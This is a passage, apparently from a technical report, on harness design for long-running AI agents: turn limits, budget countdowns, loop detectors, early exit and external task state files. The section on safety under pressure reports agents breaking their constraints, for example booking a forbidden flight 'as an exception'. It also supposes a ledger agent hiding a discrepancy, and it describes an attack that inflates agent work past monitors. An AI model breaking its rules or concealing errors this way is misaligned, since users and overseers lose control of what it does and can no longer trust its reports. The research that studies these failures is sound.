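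The small differences in the table may be due to chance. Gao and Peng ran each arrangement once, and with 100 tasks chance alone can move a solve rate by several percentage points. They examined one task that Gemini solved in 35 turns under the limit but failed after 82 turns without one, and they credit the limit with keeping the agent focused. When they repeated the task ten times each way, the agent solved it eight times with the limit and four times without, but ten repetitions are too few to rule out chance. The harm from the tightest limit is much clearer, especially for Gemini, whose solve rate fell from 63% to 26%.

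The makers of all three models have since replaced them, and the turn counts do not carry over to newer models. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran five later models on similar GitHub tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 12 turns and Qwen3 235B averaged 63, so a limit of 44 would probably stop very few of Opus's runs but many of Qwen's. An operator can still set a limit the same way, by running a sample of tasks without one and choosing a percentile of the turn counts.

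### Telling the agent how much is left

An agent that does not know about its limit cannot plan for it. Gao and Peng estimated how such an agent would perform by taking the unlimited runs and counting every solution that arrived after the limit as a failure. By this estimate, Claude would have solved 24% of tasks at the tightest limit, compared with 60% when it saw a countdown. With the limit at the 75th percentile, the figures are 63% and 71%.

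Gao and Peng got the lower figures by recalculation and never ran an agent under a silent limit. They assumed that an agent stopped by such a limit submits nothing. Some harnesses instead grade whatever work the agent has left, as *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) does after warning the agent in its instructions. Under that rule, some of the stopped runs might have passed, which would have made the countdown look less valuable. But the agents did clearly change their pace. A limit at the 25th percentile would have cut off about three-quarters of Claude's original runs, yet with the countdown Claude failed to produce a patch on only 16 tasks.

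Other researchers have added countdowns for practical reasons. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026), the harness shows the agent how many commands it has used, because agents otherwise tended to use the whole budget exploring and submit nothing. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) uses a second model to advise the agent. After step 100 of 150, the harness instructs the adviser to favour submitting finished changes, and to recommend submitting at once if the agent seems stuck in a loop.

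*Online Video Agent Harness for Long Video Understanding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that may take up to 125 steps, enough for about 42 tool calls. The harness sends increasingly urgent warnings when the agent has used 65%, 80% and 90% of its steps. The team tested Kimi K2.6 with and without these warnings on 217 video questions for which Gemini 3.1 Pro had failed to return an answer. The warnings reduced the share of runs that ended with no answer from 14.7% to zero. Accuracy rose from 35.0% to 43.8%, and average token use fell by about 12%.

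Most of the improvement probably came from answering at all, since the unwarned agent was right 41.1% of the time when it did answer. The questions are multiple choice, so a guess is sometimes right, whereas a guessed ledger entry could do damage. The warnings may not account for all of the improvement, because the same software also takes away the agent's tools near the limit and forces it to answer. The comparison seems to have switched off both features, since 29 of the unwarned runs exhausted their budget without answering.

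The exact limit mattered much less. As the team raised it from 75 steps to 150, accuracy stayed between 41.9% and 43.8%, a difference that chance could easily explain, while token use rose by 19%.

A countdown matters only if the agent is likely to reach the limit. In *CodeClash*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) gave models at most 30 turns and $1 per round in programming tournaments, and showed them running totals of both. The agents almost never reached the dollar limit, but some models often used up their turns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically took 23 turns and GPT-5 about 15, and the researchers found no correlation between such habits and winning. They also warned the agents not to run out of turns while editing the game logic, because they might then submit a program that didn't work.

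The countdown may also explain why Gao and Peng's extensions saved money. An agent that started with a limit at the 50th percentile and could continue to the 75th cost 12% to 24% less than one that started at the 75th, and it solved about as many tasks. An agent shown 52 remaining turns may work faster than one shown 64 because it has not been told that it may receive more. This is likelier than Gao and Peng's explanation, that a high fixed limit gives easy tasks more turns than they need, because unused turns cost nothing.

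Extensions also produced more wrong patches. Compared with a fixed limit at the 50th percentile, allowing Claude to continue from the 25th percentile to the 50th reduced the number of tasks with no patch from 11 to 3. But Claude solved only one more task, and wrong patches rose from 26 to 33. Gemini similarly solved three more tasks and produced nine more wrong patches. A reviewer may well prefer no patch to a wrong one that takes an hour to reject.

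Model providers now offer their own countdowns. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a setting that shows Claude how many tokens remain for the whole loop. It counts each piece of text once, even though the harness resends it every turn, so the countdown tracks new work rather than the bill. If the harness compacts the context, it must pass on the remaining budget, or the countdown restarts from the full amount.

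Anthropic calls this budget a "soft hint", which Claude may exceed to finish an action that would be disruptive to interrupt. A budget that is clearly too small can make Claude refuse the task, narrow it drastically or stop with a partial result. Anthropic suggests starting from the 99th percentile of measured use, a much looser limit than Gao and Peng's 75th. A limit at the 99th percentile affects about one ordinary run in a hundred and mainly catches extreme ones, while a limit at the 75th constrains a quarter of runs to save money.

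Telling an agent how much it has spent cannot replace an enforced limit. In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT 4.1 mini exceeded its budget on 32.8% of tasks even when the harness kept it informed of its costs. Researchers are trying to make agents better at staying within a budget. The search agent in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) plans around the tool calls it has left and, after checking a proposed answer, decides whether to continue, change direction or start again. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) trains agents to work within different budgets. Before each step, the agent must state how many tokens it will use and then keep to that number. Even a well-trained agent can misjudge a task, so the harness still has to track usage and enforce the limit.

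### Limits for work that lasts days

Percentiles are useful for setting limits when an operator has many similar tasks, but a job that lasts for days may be the first of its kind. A limit taken from bug-fixing runs would have ended Salesforce's ten-day campaign almost at once. A limit high enough to let it finish, perhaps 20,000 turns, would also let a stuck agent waste that many. By this argument, fixed limits are obsolete for long work.

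One option is to grant turns in instalments and extend the run only after demonstrated progress. Suppose the ledger agent has 4,000 bank-statement lines to match and normally matches one per turn. The harness allows it 200 turns, then runs a program that counts the new matches. If there are at least 150, the agent receives another 200 turns. An agent that keeps meeting this threshold can finish the task. If the agent gets completely stuck, it can waste at most 250 turns. That would happen if it got stuck after matching 150 lines in the first 150 turns of an instalment, wasting the remaining 50 turns and the next 200. The operator still needs to set a maximum number of instalments, or the outer loop has no limit.

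Evidence of progress has to come from something other than the agent's estimate. Lin and colleagues replayed recorded runs turn by turn and asked each model to estimate how much more budget it needed or to flag the task as impossible. On all four kinds of task, all five models underestimated the budget they still needed more often than they overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, they still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget had been used. An agent's request for more turns is therefore weak evidence that it will use them well, although stopping runs that a model flagged as impossible did save tokens.

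Early behaviour may be a better guide. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) presents a method that predicts from the first 20 to 60 steps whether a coding run will succeed. With one of the two models tested, the method needed only 20 steps to choose between attempts better than the best existing method that read complete runs, and it used 84.7% fewer tokens. The method works because agents often correct small mistakes but rarely abandon a wrong theory about the cause of a bug. This supports refusing to extend a run that has started badly, at least in coding.

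Progress is harder to judge in other work, such as research, where an agent may find nothing for three days and then find the answer on the fourth. A simple count can also mislead. The ledger agent could reach 150 matches by pairing payments carelessly, so the program has to check that the amounts and dates agree. None of these studies tested progress-based extensions on work lasting days. Gao and Peng extended every unfinished run, whether or not it was making progress.

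Another option is to let a person decide at each limit. Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes a dollar cap that pauses an agent and keeps its history and working environment. When the operator raises the cap, the work resumes automatically. Avilla (2026) argues for such a cap in *Budgets* because an unattended agent can retry an unreliable test until morning, and the operator finds out when the invoice arrives. The drawback is the delay until someone responds.

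A fixed limit can still suit long work if the operator bases it on the project's budget. Salesforce capped GPU-hours in its campaign, so it did not need to predict the number of turns.

### Whether tighter limits make agents safer

The turn-limit experiments by Gao and Peng, the video team and the CodeClash team measured cost and task success but did not count harmful acts, so they cannot show whether a tighter limit makes an agent safer. A shorter run gives an agent fewer opportunities to do harm, although the risk is rarely the same on every turn. But a deadline might encourage unsafe shortcuts. For example, with three turns left, the ledger agent could post a balancing entry that makes the totals agree and hides the discrepancy it was supposed to find.

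Gao and Peng's results give indirect evidence of whether agents rush, because careless work under a countdown should raise the share of submitted patches that fail. Without a limit, 25 of Claude's 100 patches (25%) were wrong, compared with 24 of 84 (29%) at the tightest limit. For GPT 4.1, the share fell from 38% to 34%. These figures show no clear sign of rushing, but there could still have been some, because the agents probably submitted patches mainly for the easier tasks. The figures also don't measure more serious harm, such as deleting a database.

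Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, studied rule-breaking more directly by giving agents goals that conflicted with their rules. In one case, an agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by 9 a.m. without using air travel. It searched the trains, found that the fastest would arrive five hours late, and decided to book a flight "as an exception". When the request was not urgent, the agent refused and explained that no permitted route existed.

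Under high pressure, GPT-4o's compliance with its constraints fell from 71% to 55%, while its success rate at reaching the goal rose from 61% to 69%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's compliance fell further, from 69% to 47%, and its success rate also fell. Repeating the rules prominently in GPT-4o's instructions did not reduce the decline. Many of the constraints were ordinary ones, such as hotel rules and budgets, so the percentages do not measure serious harm.

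Jiang and Tang list small step budgets as a possible source of pressure, because an agent may run out of turns for the checks it is supposed to make. But their main experiment created pressure through urgent requests and conflicting rules, and did not vary the step budget. In a preliminary test, they lengthened travel-planning runs to more than fifty steps and the agents satisfied fewer constraints, which suggests instead that shorter runs could be safer.

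Hiding the urgency and the failed attempts from the agent's planner reduced Gemini's loss of compliance from 22 percentage points to about 13, but GPT-4o's only from 17 to 15. Doing the same with turn limits would mean enforcing a limit without showing the planner a countdown, but the countdown helps agents finish in time.

*PropensityBench* (2025) comes closer to testing a deadline, because one of its forms of pressure reduces the time allowed for a task. Its ten pressure levels, however, are predefined descriptions of the situation rather than changes in an enforced turn limit. A direct test would run the same agent on the same tasks under several turn limits, with and without a countdown, and count both forbidden actions and solved tasks.

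## Telling a loop from slow progress

A harness needs a test for progress to stop stuck agents, or to grant more turns only to agents that are advancing. Static analysis like that of Hou and colleagues cannot provide such a test. Most harnesses check for repetition, which is easy to measure, but an agent can repeat itself while making progress or be stuck without repeating itself.

### What counts as progress

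Progress is a change in the state of the task that brings it closer to completion. The state includes what the agent has learned as well as what it has altered. The ledger agent makes progress when it matches a bank-statement line, moves an unmatchable line to the list of exceptions, or confirms that a missing payment is not in a particular account. It makes no progress when it repeats a search whose answer it already has, or when it posts a wrong entry, which changes the ledger but adds work.

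Lu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful*, measure progress by dividing a task into *K* subgoals. If *g*<sub>*i*</sub> is the number of subgoals satisfied at step *i*, the progress rate at step *t* is

max(*g*<sub>0</sub>, *g*<sub>1</sub>, …, *g*<sub>*t*</sub>) / *K*.

An agent that has satisfied three of four subgoals scores 75%. The score never falls, so it does not show when an agent has undone its own work. Someone also has to write the subgoals in advance, and few real tasks come with such a list.

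Repetition is a poor sign that an agent is stuck in a loop. Suppose the bank needs twenty minutes to prepare the March statement, and the ledger agent requests it once a minute. The agent makes twenty identical calls and receives "not ready" nineteen times, but it is right to keep waiting.

Suppose the agent is looking for an invoice from a supplier called Halden, but nobody entered the invoice in the ledger. The agent searches for "Halden invoice March", then "Halden bill March", then eight other variations. All ten calls are different, but the agent learns nothing new after the first few.

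A loop is hardest to recognize when two agents undo each other's edits. One classifies a train fare as travel, and the other, following different instructions, moves it to client expenses. Every edit succeeds, and each agent appears to be correcting mistakes. The problem is visible only in the entry's history, which alternates between the same two values.

### How detectors work

The simplest detector converts each tool call's name and arguments into a hash, a short code that is the same whenever the text is the same, and looks for repeats among recent calls. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines calls *i* and *j* as a loop if their hashes match and *j* − *i* is no more than a window *W*. A single repeat satisfies this rule, so practical detectors usually wait for several. The agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) keeps the hashes of the last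 20 calls and catches a loop within three repetitions. Its developers added the check after agents kept trying to read files that did not exist, a pattern their turn limits were too coarse to catch.

A stricter detector also compares results. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) counts a call as looping only if an earlier identical call returned exactly the same result. Repeated checks on a job that return "40% complete" and then "45% complete" are not counted as looping, but repeated queries to a bank that keep returning "not ready" are.

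Either rule can miss an agent that alternates between two actions, because consecutive calls differ and the window may be short. A separate check can detect the sequence A, B, A, B. A more general version detects longer cycles by comparing the last *p* steps with the *p* steps before them, for several values of *p*.

A detector can look for reworded repetition by measuring text similarity. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) compares an agent's consecutive reasoning steps using Jaccard similarity, the number of words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both, and flags scores above 75%. The Halden searches, "Halden invoice March" and "Halden bill March", score only 50% because they share two of four distinct words. Their results, both "no match", score 100%. But an agent that checks ten different accounts also gets "no match" ten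 times while making progress, since each result rules out one account.

*AgentLoop* (2026) combines the similarity of successive calls and results with a verifier that tracks what information is still missing. Its controller can let the agent continue, make it answer, or end the run.

Another approach is to monitor the state of the task instead of the calls. After each turn, the harness hashes the ledger and counts the turns since the hash last changed. To catch the two agents reversing each other's changes to the train fare, it must compare the new hash with all earlier ones, because the ledger does change on every turn. The hash should exclude details such as a "last opened" time, which would make an idle agent appear busy. It also needs to include what the agent has learned, because otherwise an agent could spend an hour on useful reading and appear idle.

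Finally, the harness can prompt a model to read the recent steps and judge whether the agent is stuck. The model can recognise that ten searches were all for the same invoice, or that the agent should keep waiting for a slow bank. However, each check requires another model call, and its judgement can be wrong.

### One trace through two detectors

Suppose two detectors monitor the ledger agent. The exact-match detector raises an alarm at the third identical call within 20 calls, whatever the results. The state-change detector raises one after four consecutive turns without a change to the ledger. The agent waits for the March statement, posts a bank fee and then looks for the Halden invoice, which does not exist.

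| Turn | Call | Result | Exact match | State change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read March statement | Not ready | – | 1 turn unchanged |
| 2 | Read March statement | Not ready | – | 2 turns unchanged |
| 3 | Read March statement | Statement | **False alarm** | 3 turns unchanged |
| 4 | Post bank fee | Posted | – | Changed, count resets |
| 5 | Search "Halden invoice March" | No match | – | 1 turn unchanged |
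| 6 | Search "Halden bill March" | No match | – | 2 turns unchanged |
| 7 | Search "payment to Halden" | No match | – | 3 turns unchanged |
| 8 | Search "Halden Ltd" | No match | **Miss** | **Correct alarm** |

If the exact-match detector checks calls before the harness runs them, it blocks the call that would have delivered the statement. It also misses the futile searches because their wording differs. The state-change detector classifies both cases correctly, but partly by luck, because it would also have raised a false alarm if the bank had taken one turn longer.

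A better way to handle a slow job is for the harness to offer a tool that returns only when the statement is ready or a time limit expires, so that the agent makes one call instead of twenty. Even this may not prevent false alarms. LyalinDotCom reports in *Long-running shell commands incorrectly trigger loop detection* that a single slow search through a large folder caused Gemini CLI, Google's open-source coding agent, to warn of a potential loop.

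### Detection in OpenHands and Gemini CLI

OpenHands' *Agent Stuck Detector* documents the checks in another open-source coding agent. By default, the detector looks for five patterns:

| Pattern | Threshold |
|---|---|
| The same action with the same result | 4 times |
| The same action ending in an error | 3 times |
| Consecutive agent messages without user input or progress | 3 messages |
| Two action-result pairs in alternation | 6 cycles |
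| Errors from an overfull context window | Repeated |

The detector ignores superficial differences such as timestamps but compares the reasoning attached to each action, so it might miss an agent that explains the same call differently each time. It also examines only what has happened since the user's last message, so if the user types "continue", it no longer counts the earlier repetitions. OpenRouter's *Doom Loop Detection* describes a detector that keeps its counts after a new message and can restore them when a saved conversation resumes. OpenRouter acknowledges that this detector does not catch loops with changing inputs, such as the Halden searches.

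Gemini CLI counts repeated tool calls and repeated sentences, and periodically asks a model to judge the run (Google, 2025). According to a developer's comments in koda_core's *loop_guard.rs*, which imitates the check for repeated calls, Gemini CLI first tells the model to take a step back and stops the run only if it detects a loop again. The same developer writes that Claude Code and Codex have no loop detection and trust the model instead.

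The judge in Gemini CLI misclassified ordinary batch work, such as adding a header to many files, as a loop. SandyTao520 (2026) traced this to several causes in *fix(core): reduce LLM-based loop detection false positives*. The judge saw only the recent turns and was not given the user's request. Its instructions used vague phrases such as "a decent number of times" and did not tell it to compare the arguments of the calls. As a result, it treated edits to twenty different files as repeats of the same edit.

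The revised judge receives the user's request and must compare file names, line numbers and content. An automated reviewer warned that text in the request could mislead the judge, so SandyTao520 marked the request off from the judge's instructions. The first check moved from turn 30 to turn 40, and the default interval between checks rose from 3 turns to 10. These changes should reduce false alarms, but a loop that begins on turn 5 and varies its wording can now run for 35 turns before the first check.

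Other developers have had similar trouble. Roo Code's developers fixed false "stuck in a loop" errors that appeared when the coding agent used its tools repeatedly. Since 2025, Gemini CLI users have been able to turn off loop detection for a session when it reports a loop, according to Google's *Gemini CLI Changelog*. This lets a legitimate job continue, but the rest of the session runs without the check, so a turn limit has to serve as the fallback.

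### How closely loops track failure

*TIDE* (Xi'an Jiaotong University and others, February 2026) defines a measure of looping that can be calculated after a run. It defines a cycle as a series of actions that returns the environment to an earlier state, or a single action that changes nothing. A cycle becomes a loop when the agent immediately repeats it with the same actions. The Loop Ratio is the share of all actions that belong to these repeats. If an agent makes the same failed call four times in a row during a ten-action run, the first call counts as exploration and the other three as looping, so the ratio is 30%.

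This definition covers the two agents that keep reversing each other, provided someone combines their actions into one trace. It still counts waiting for the bank as a loop, and it misses the reworded searches because each one is a different action.

The researchers compared the Loop Ratio with improvement during a run. They measured improvement as the average, over all turns, of the share of tasks an agent had solved so far, which gives early solutions more weight. In FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into holes, tasks with more looping showed less improvement for all four models they plotted. But agents can also fail without looping. Llama 3.1 8B had a Loop Ratio of only 0.9% on a set of household tasks, yet solved just 16.4% of them.

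*TIDE* reports that larger models in the same family loop less, but its figures include an exception. Between the 4-billion and 30-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, the loop ratio fell from 36.7% to 5.7% on a shopping task but rose from 32.0% to 37.7% in FrozenLake. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never looped in any of the five environments. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

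Loops may be as much a symptom of a hard task as a cause of failure. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (Zenkri and Brock, 2026) gives some evidence that they contribute to failure. GPT-4o, now an old model, had to open a simulated puzzle box, and the researchers sometimes told it the opposite of what its last action had achieved. With 40% of the reports reversed, it looped about a quarter less often and succeeded 2.85 times as often as with accurate reports. The false reports may also have helped in other ways, such as by making the agent try more moves.

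The DeLoop study allows an estimate of how often a detector would stop a run that was going to succeed. The team ran Gemini 3.1 Pro on 300 tasks in CodeGym, which turns coding problems into tasks that an agent solves through tool calls. Of the runs that contained at least one exact repeat, 48% failed, compared with 12% of the others. The published percentages work out as follows:

| | Failed | Succeeded |
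|---|---|---|
| At least one exact repeat | 49 | 54 |
| No exact repeat | 23 | 174 |

A detector that ended every run at its first exact repeat would have ended 49 of the 72 failures and 54 of the 228 successes, a false-alarm rate of about 24%. The repeated calls in those 54 runs were still wasted, but the agents recovered. A higher threshold would end fewer successes but also fewer failures. The rates would differ in other settings, because the harness compacted the history after only 1,400 tokens, and compaction makes loops more common.

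A loop detector that also flags near-duplicate calls would interrupt useful work. These calls use the same tool with different arguments and either return the same result or differ only slightly. When Chen, Singh and colleagues counted them with another model, Qwen3-8B, the calls were more common in tasks the agent solved than in those it failed, presumably because trying small variations is often a sensible way to explore. Repeated calls that returned new information were associated with failure even more strongly than exact repeats were, which suggests that hard tasks cause much of the repetition.

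### What to do after an alarm

The harness can refuse a repeated call, advise the agent to change course or end the run. Chen, Singh and colleagues tested a blocker that refused exact repeats and returned the earlier result with a warning. Qwen3-8B still proposed a repeat in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the blocker. With the blocker, it solved no more tasks and used slightly more tokens. Blocking can still prevent damage or charges from the repeated call, as in the $50,000 ledger incident. But an agent waiting on a bank would never learn that the bank was ready, because the blocker would keep returning the old "not ready" result.

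Training the model on its own loops worked better. The training taught it to prefer the action that eventually broke each loop, and cut the share of tasks with a loop from 57.3% to 6.1%, while the success rate stayed at about 25%. The training also made the agent more reluctant to retry when retrying was reasonable. Where an earlier identical call had returned something different, it repeated the call 36.1% of the time, down from 51.7%.

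When a loop detector mistakes slow progress for a loop, advising the agent disrupts its work less than stopping it. *RADAgent* (2026) describes an agent for genetic-sequencing analysis whose harness responds to repeated calls by telling the model to summarise its work. The harness did this 14 times, and the loop ended in 12 of those cases. In the other two, the agent continued until it reached its call limit.

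Lu and colleagues tested two ways of ending a run early. In the intrinsic method, the instructions let the agent write "EXIT" when it considers the task finished or sees no way forward. In the extrinsic method, the harness prompts the same model after every step to decide whether the run should stop, and accepts only "yes" or "no".

The benefit of early exit is measured by counting redundant steps, which are the steps a failed run takes after it last completes a subgoal. A failed run that completes its last subgoal on step 12 and ends on step 20 has eight redundant steps. The harm is measured as the progress rate without early exit minus the progress rate with it, and any gain counts as zero. The table gives the results of the extrinsic method for two sizes of Llama 3.1 and a Mistral model, with a limit of 40 steps.

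| Model and task | Success | Average steps | Redundant steps | Progress lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, household tasks | 76.1% → 70.2% | 19.0 → 13.4 | 2.3 → 1.4 | 8.7 points |
| Llama 70B, science experiments | 34.4% → 27.8% | 31.4 → 17.4 | 15.7 → 6.0 | 9.0 points |
| Llama 8B, grid navigation | 41.1% → 16.1% | 27.1 → 6.6 | 8.2 → 1.6 | 30.5 points |
| Mistral 24B, household tasks | 58.2% → 57.5% | 25.9 → 20.5 | 5.0 → 4.5 | 10.8 points |
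| Mistral 24B, science experiments | 15.6% → 3.3% | 36.9 → 9.5 | 16.0 → 4.3 | 20.7 points |

Lu and colleagues call the performance loss minor. That is fair for some combinations, but Llama 8B lost more than half its successes in grid navigation. The intrinsic method could also cause large losses, cutting Mistral 24B's success on household tasks from 58.2% to 31.3%.

The figures for lost progress count only the tasks that went worse, so they can overstate the overall decline. Mistral 24B lost 10.8 points on household tasks by this measure, although its average progress fell by less than one point. Some of the apparent loss is probably ordinary variation between runs.

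Stopping early is more useful if another model takes over the task. When Mistral 24B handed its abandoned household tasks to Llama 70B within the same 40-step limit, the success rate rose by more than 10%. Much of the gain presumably came from Llama being the stronger model. Both models date from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about current agents, but current agents still face a trade-off between stopping too early and too late.

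### Waste in runs that succeed

An attacker can also cause a loop deliberately. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) showed in a simulator that an attack can make an agent do far more work than necessary while still completing its task. In the most extreme case, the average output per request rose 658-fold, from 87 tokens to 57,255. With Llama 3.3 70B, 96.2% of attacked requests still succeeded, compared with 98.1% without the attack. Monitors that examined the agent's outputs or trajectory seldom flagged the attack.

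Checking only whether the final answer is correct would not reveal this waste, but comparing a run's output with the usual output for similar tasks would. Even the smallest average increase was about 66-fold, so a limit of ten times the normal output would have stopped a typical attacked run early.

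## Task state kept outside the model

An agent can loop because it has lost its record of what it has tried. Suppose the ledger agent searches for the Halden invoice on turn 40, compaction drops the result, and the agent searches again on turn 90. A loop detector might interrupt the repetition, but a stored record of the first search would have made the second one unnecessary.

External task state is a record of this kind, kept outside the context window together with the task's plan and constraints. The agent or the harness brings parts of it back into the context as needed.

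A larger context window holds more text, but the text is gone when the session ends. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how agents store information, notes that models also tend to overlook information in the middle of a long text. A compaction summary stays inside the context window, so the next compaction summarises the summary. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes compaction as an irreversible decision, made when it is hard to know which details later turns will need. The harness can recover lost details only if it stored the original text elsewhere.

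Many products also keep a memory about the user, such as the accountant's preferred date format. This memory is useful in every task, but it does not record which lines of the March statement the agent has matched. Zhou and colleagues treat user memory separately from live task state because the two need different rules. User memory should last and raises privacy questions, while live task state changes quickly and loses its value once it is out of date.

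### One state file before and after a restart

A state file begins with the goal and any constraints on how the agent may reach it. A checklist divides the goal into items and gives the status of each. The file also lists the actions the agent has tried, including those that failed, and their results. A checkpoint marks where the run can resume, and a completion test determines whether the work is finished.

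Suppose the ledger agent's harness saves its state at 14:02 and crashes a minute later, just after sending a $12 bank fee to the ledger. The harness restarts at 14:20.

| Part | Saved at 14:02 | After the restart |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Match every line of the March statement or list it as an exception | Unchanged |
| Constraint | Leave closed accounts alone (accountant's request) | Unchanged |
| Checklist | Lines 1–1,200 done, 1,201–4,000 to do | Lines 310 and 744 reopened |
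| Attempted actions | Date tool failed 3 times on entry 88; 4 searches for Halden found nothing | Unchanged |
| Results | 14 corrections posted | 15 corrections posted |
| In progress | Bank fee, label M-57, about to be sent | Ledger confirms M-57 |
| Checkpoint | Turn 1,310, ledger version 9,114 | Turn 1,310, ledger version 9,131 |
| Completion test | 2,800 lines unexplained | 2,802 lines unexplained |

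After reloading the file, the harness looks up M-57, the idempotency key it saved before sending the fee, in the ledger. The entry went through, so the harness does not send the fee again. It also compares the ledger's version numbers. The ledger has changed 17 times since the checkpoint, once for the fee and 16 times for entries a colleague posted, so the harness rechecks the finished lines and reopens the two that no longer match. It passes the state to the model only after these checks. The state shows that trying the date tool on entry 88 again would be pointless.

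### Notes, logs and short-lived agents

In the simplest design, the agent keeps its own notes. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes a run of about 25 hours in which GPT-5.3-Codex built a design tool. A developer put the specification, plan, constraints and status in text files that the agent could reread, and the agent ran tests after each milestone. OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* recommends a plan that is a "living document", and reports that a very similar one let Codex work for more than seven hours from a single prompt. Both describe successful runs, and neither includes a comparison run without the files.

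Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agents* describes a coding project divided into many sessions. In the first session, the agent sets up the project. In each later one, it advances the work and updates a progress file. Each session starts with an empty context, so the agent reads that file and the history of code changes to find out where the work stands.

Anthropic calls this a context reset. *Harness design for long-running application development* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as its context filled, and that compaction alone did not solve the problem. Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped doing this, so Anthropic dropped the resets and went back to compaction. A design that one model needs may therefore add unnecessary overhead when a newer model replaces it.

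The harness can also maintain the task state. In Anthropic's Managed Agents service, the harness writes each event of a session to a log outside the context window. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event. The harness can retrieve any part of the log for the model, including text that compaction has removed from the context window.

*MEMEX(RL)* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) pairs a short summary with a full archive. In one example, an agent fixing a bug in a mathematics library builds up about 5,400 tokens over six steps. It archives the search results and code excerpts under six labels and continues with a 300-token summary that lists the labels. When it needs an excerpt again, it can retrieve the exact text.

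The archive helps only if the agent consults it. In a household game that Wang and colleagues had made harder, training raised retrievals from about one per task to six or seven, and the success rate from 24.2% to 85.6%. The agent had the archive before and after training, so the improvement does not measure the benefit of having one.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *InfiAgent*, rebuild the context from files at every step. If *F*<sub>*t*</sub> is the set of files at step *t*, the model reads

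*c*<sub>*t*</sub> = *g*(*F*<sub>*t*</sub>, *a*<sub>*t*−*k*</sub>, …, *a*<sub>*t*−1</sub>),

where the *a* terms are the agent's last *k* actions (about ten) and *g* is a fixed procedure that combines them with a snapshot of the files. The files can grow indefinitely while the context stays small, provided that the snapshot has a maximum size. To consult a long document, the agent calls a tool that has a separate model read it and return only the answer.

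A bounded context greatly reduces the number of tokens the model processes in a long run. In the earlier example, the run opens with 5,000 tokens and adds 1,000 per turn, so the model processes 504.5 million tokens over 1,000 turns. If the harness instead sends only the opening 5,000 tokens, 3,000 tokens of task state and the last ten turns each time, the total is about 18 million.

The bill falls by less because providers cannot reuse text from the cache if it changes every turn. If only the opening comes from the cache, at a tenth of the normal price, the 1,000 turns cost as much as 13.5 million full-price tokens, compared with 51 million for the fully cached trajectory. Over 100 turns, the bounded run costs about twice as much as the cached one, at 1.3 million compared with 639,000.

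In *Stateless Language Agents*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026) split a run among short-lived agents. "Stateless" means an agent carries nothing over between sessions, although it still receives information at the start of each. The harness stores every candidate solution with its measured score. An agent called the Advisor reads a summary of these records and assigns experiments to several Workers. Each Worker receives the task, its assignment, its current candidate and brief feedback on its last attempt. Operating-system restrictions prevent each Worker from accessing the other Workers' files and the full history, and the harness clears the Worker's session after every trial.

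In the ledger task, one Worker might receive only the unmatched Halden payments. The harness would have to include the order about closed accounts, because the Worker would have no other way to learn of it.

### Whether stored state helps agents finish

Yu and colleagues tested InfiAgent by asking it to read 80 academic papers, summarise each one and rate its relevance. A paper counted as covered if its summary included at least one statement about the paper's content, beyond the title and publication details. The researchers also tested a version that relied on compressed context instead of the files. The table gives the average number of papers covered, with the lowest and highest results in brackets.

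| Model | With files | Without files |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.1 (15–80) | 3.2 (1–7) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0 (80–80) | 21.1 (20–25) |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 80.0 (80–80) | 27.7 (11–77) |

The differences are large, but Yu and colleagues do not state how many runs they averaged. The task also suits external state unusually well, because a simple program could work through its 80 separate items in order. Coverage does not measure whether a summary is correct. Claude Code, running the same Claude model, covered an average of 29.1 papers, but that comparison is weaker because, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, commercial products may have undocumented stopping rules.

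Zhang and colleagues tested Stateless Language Agents (SLA) on nine tasks in which a program scores each attempt, such as speeding up code or rewriting software in another language. They compared it with three other research systems, giving each the same number of tokens, up to a billion per run. SLA had the best final result on every task.

The most reliable result comes from an Anthropic task that asks agents to reduce the processor cycles a program needs. Each system ran three times with OpenAI's Codex. SLA averaged 1,112 cycles, compared with 1,276 for the next best system. The worst SLA run beat all nine runs of the other systems. SLA matched the runner-up's final average after 68 million tokens, while the runner-up used 986 million to reach it.

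Most of the other comparisons use a single run per system, because one run can cost thousands of dollars. On four software-engineering tasks, SLA was behind after a quarter of the budget but finished 0.9 to 6.8 points ahead. Chance could easily explain the smallest of these leads, but is less likely to explain wins on all nine tasks.

The study does not isolate the effect of statelessness, because the researchers never tested a version of SLA whose agents kept their conversations. They did test a version in which each Worker could read the full history and the other Workers' candidates. On the processor task, these Workers finished between 5 and 11 cycles worse over 100 million tokens, and 224 cycles worse over a billion, though the larger figure comes from one run. These results suggest that storing everything and letting every agent read it can be worse than giving each agent a well-chosen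 part.

### When to bring state back

An agent can also fail to use information that is still in its context. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this "behavioral state decay" in *Remember When It Matters*. Their remedy, which Meta published in July 2026, is a second model that monitors the acting agent and determines when to send it a reminder.

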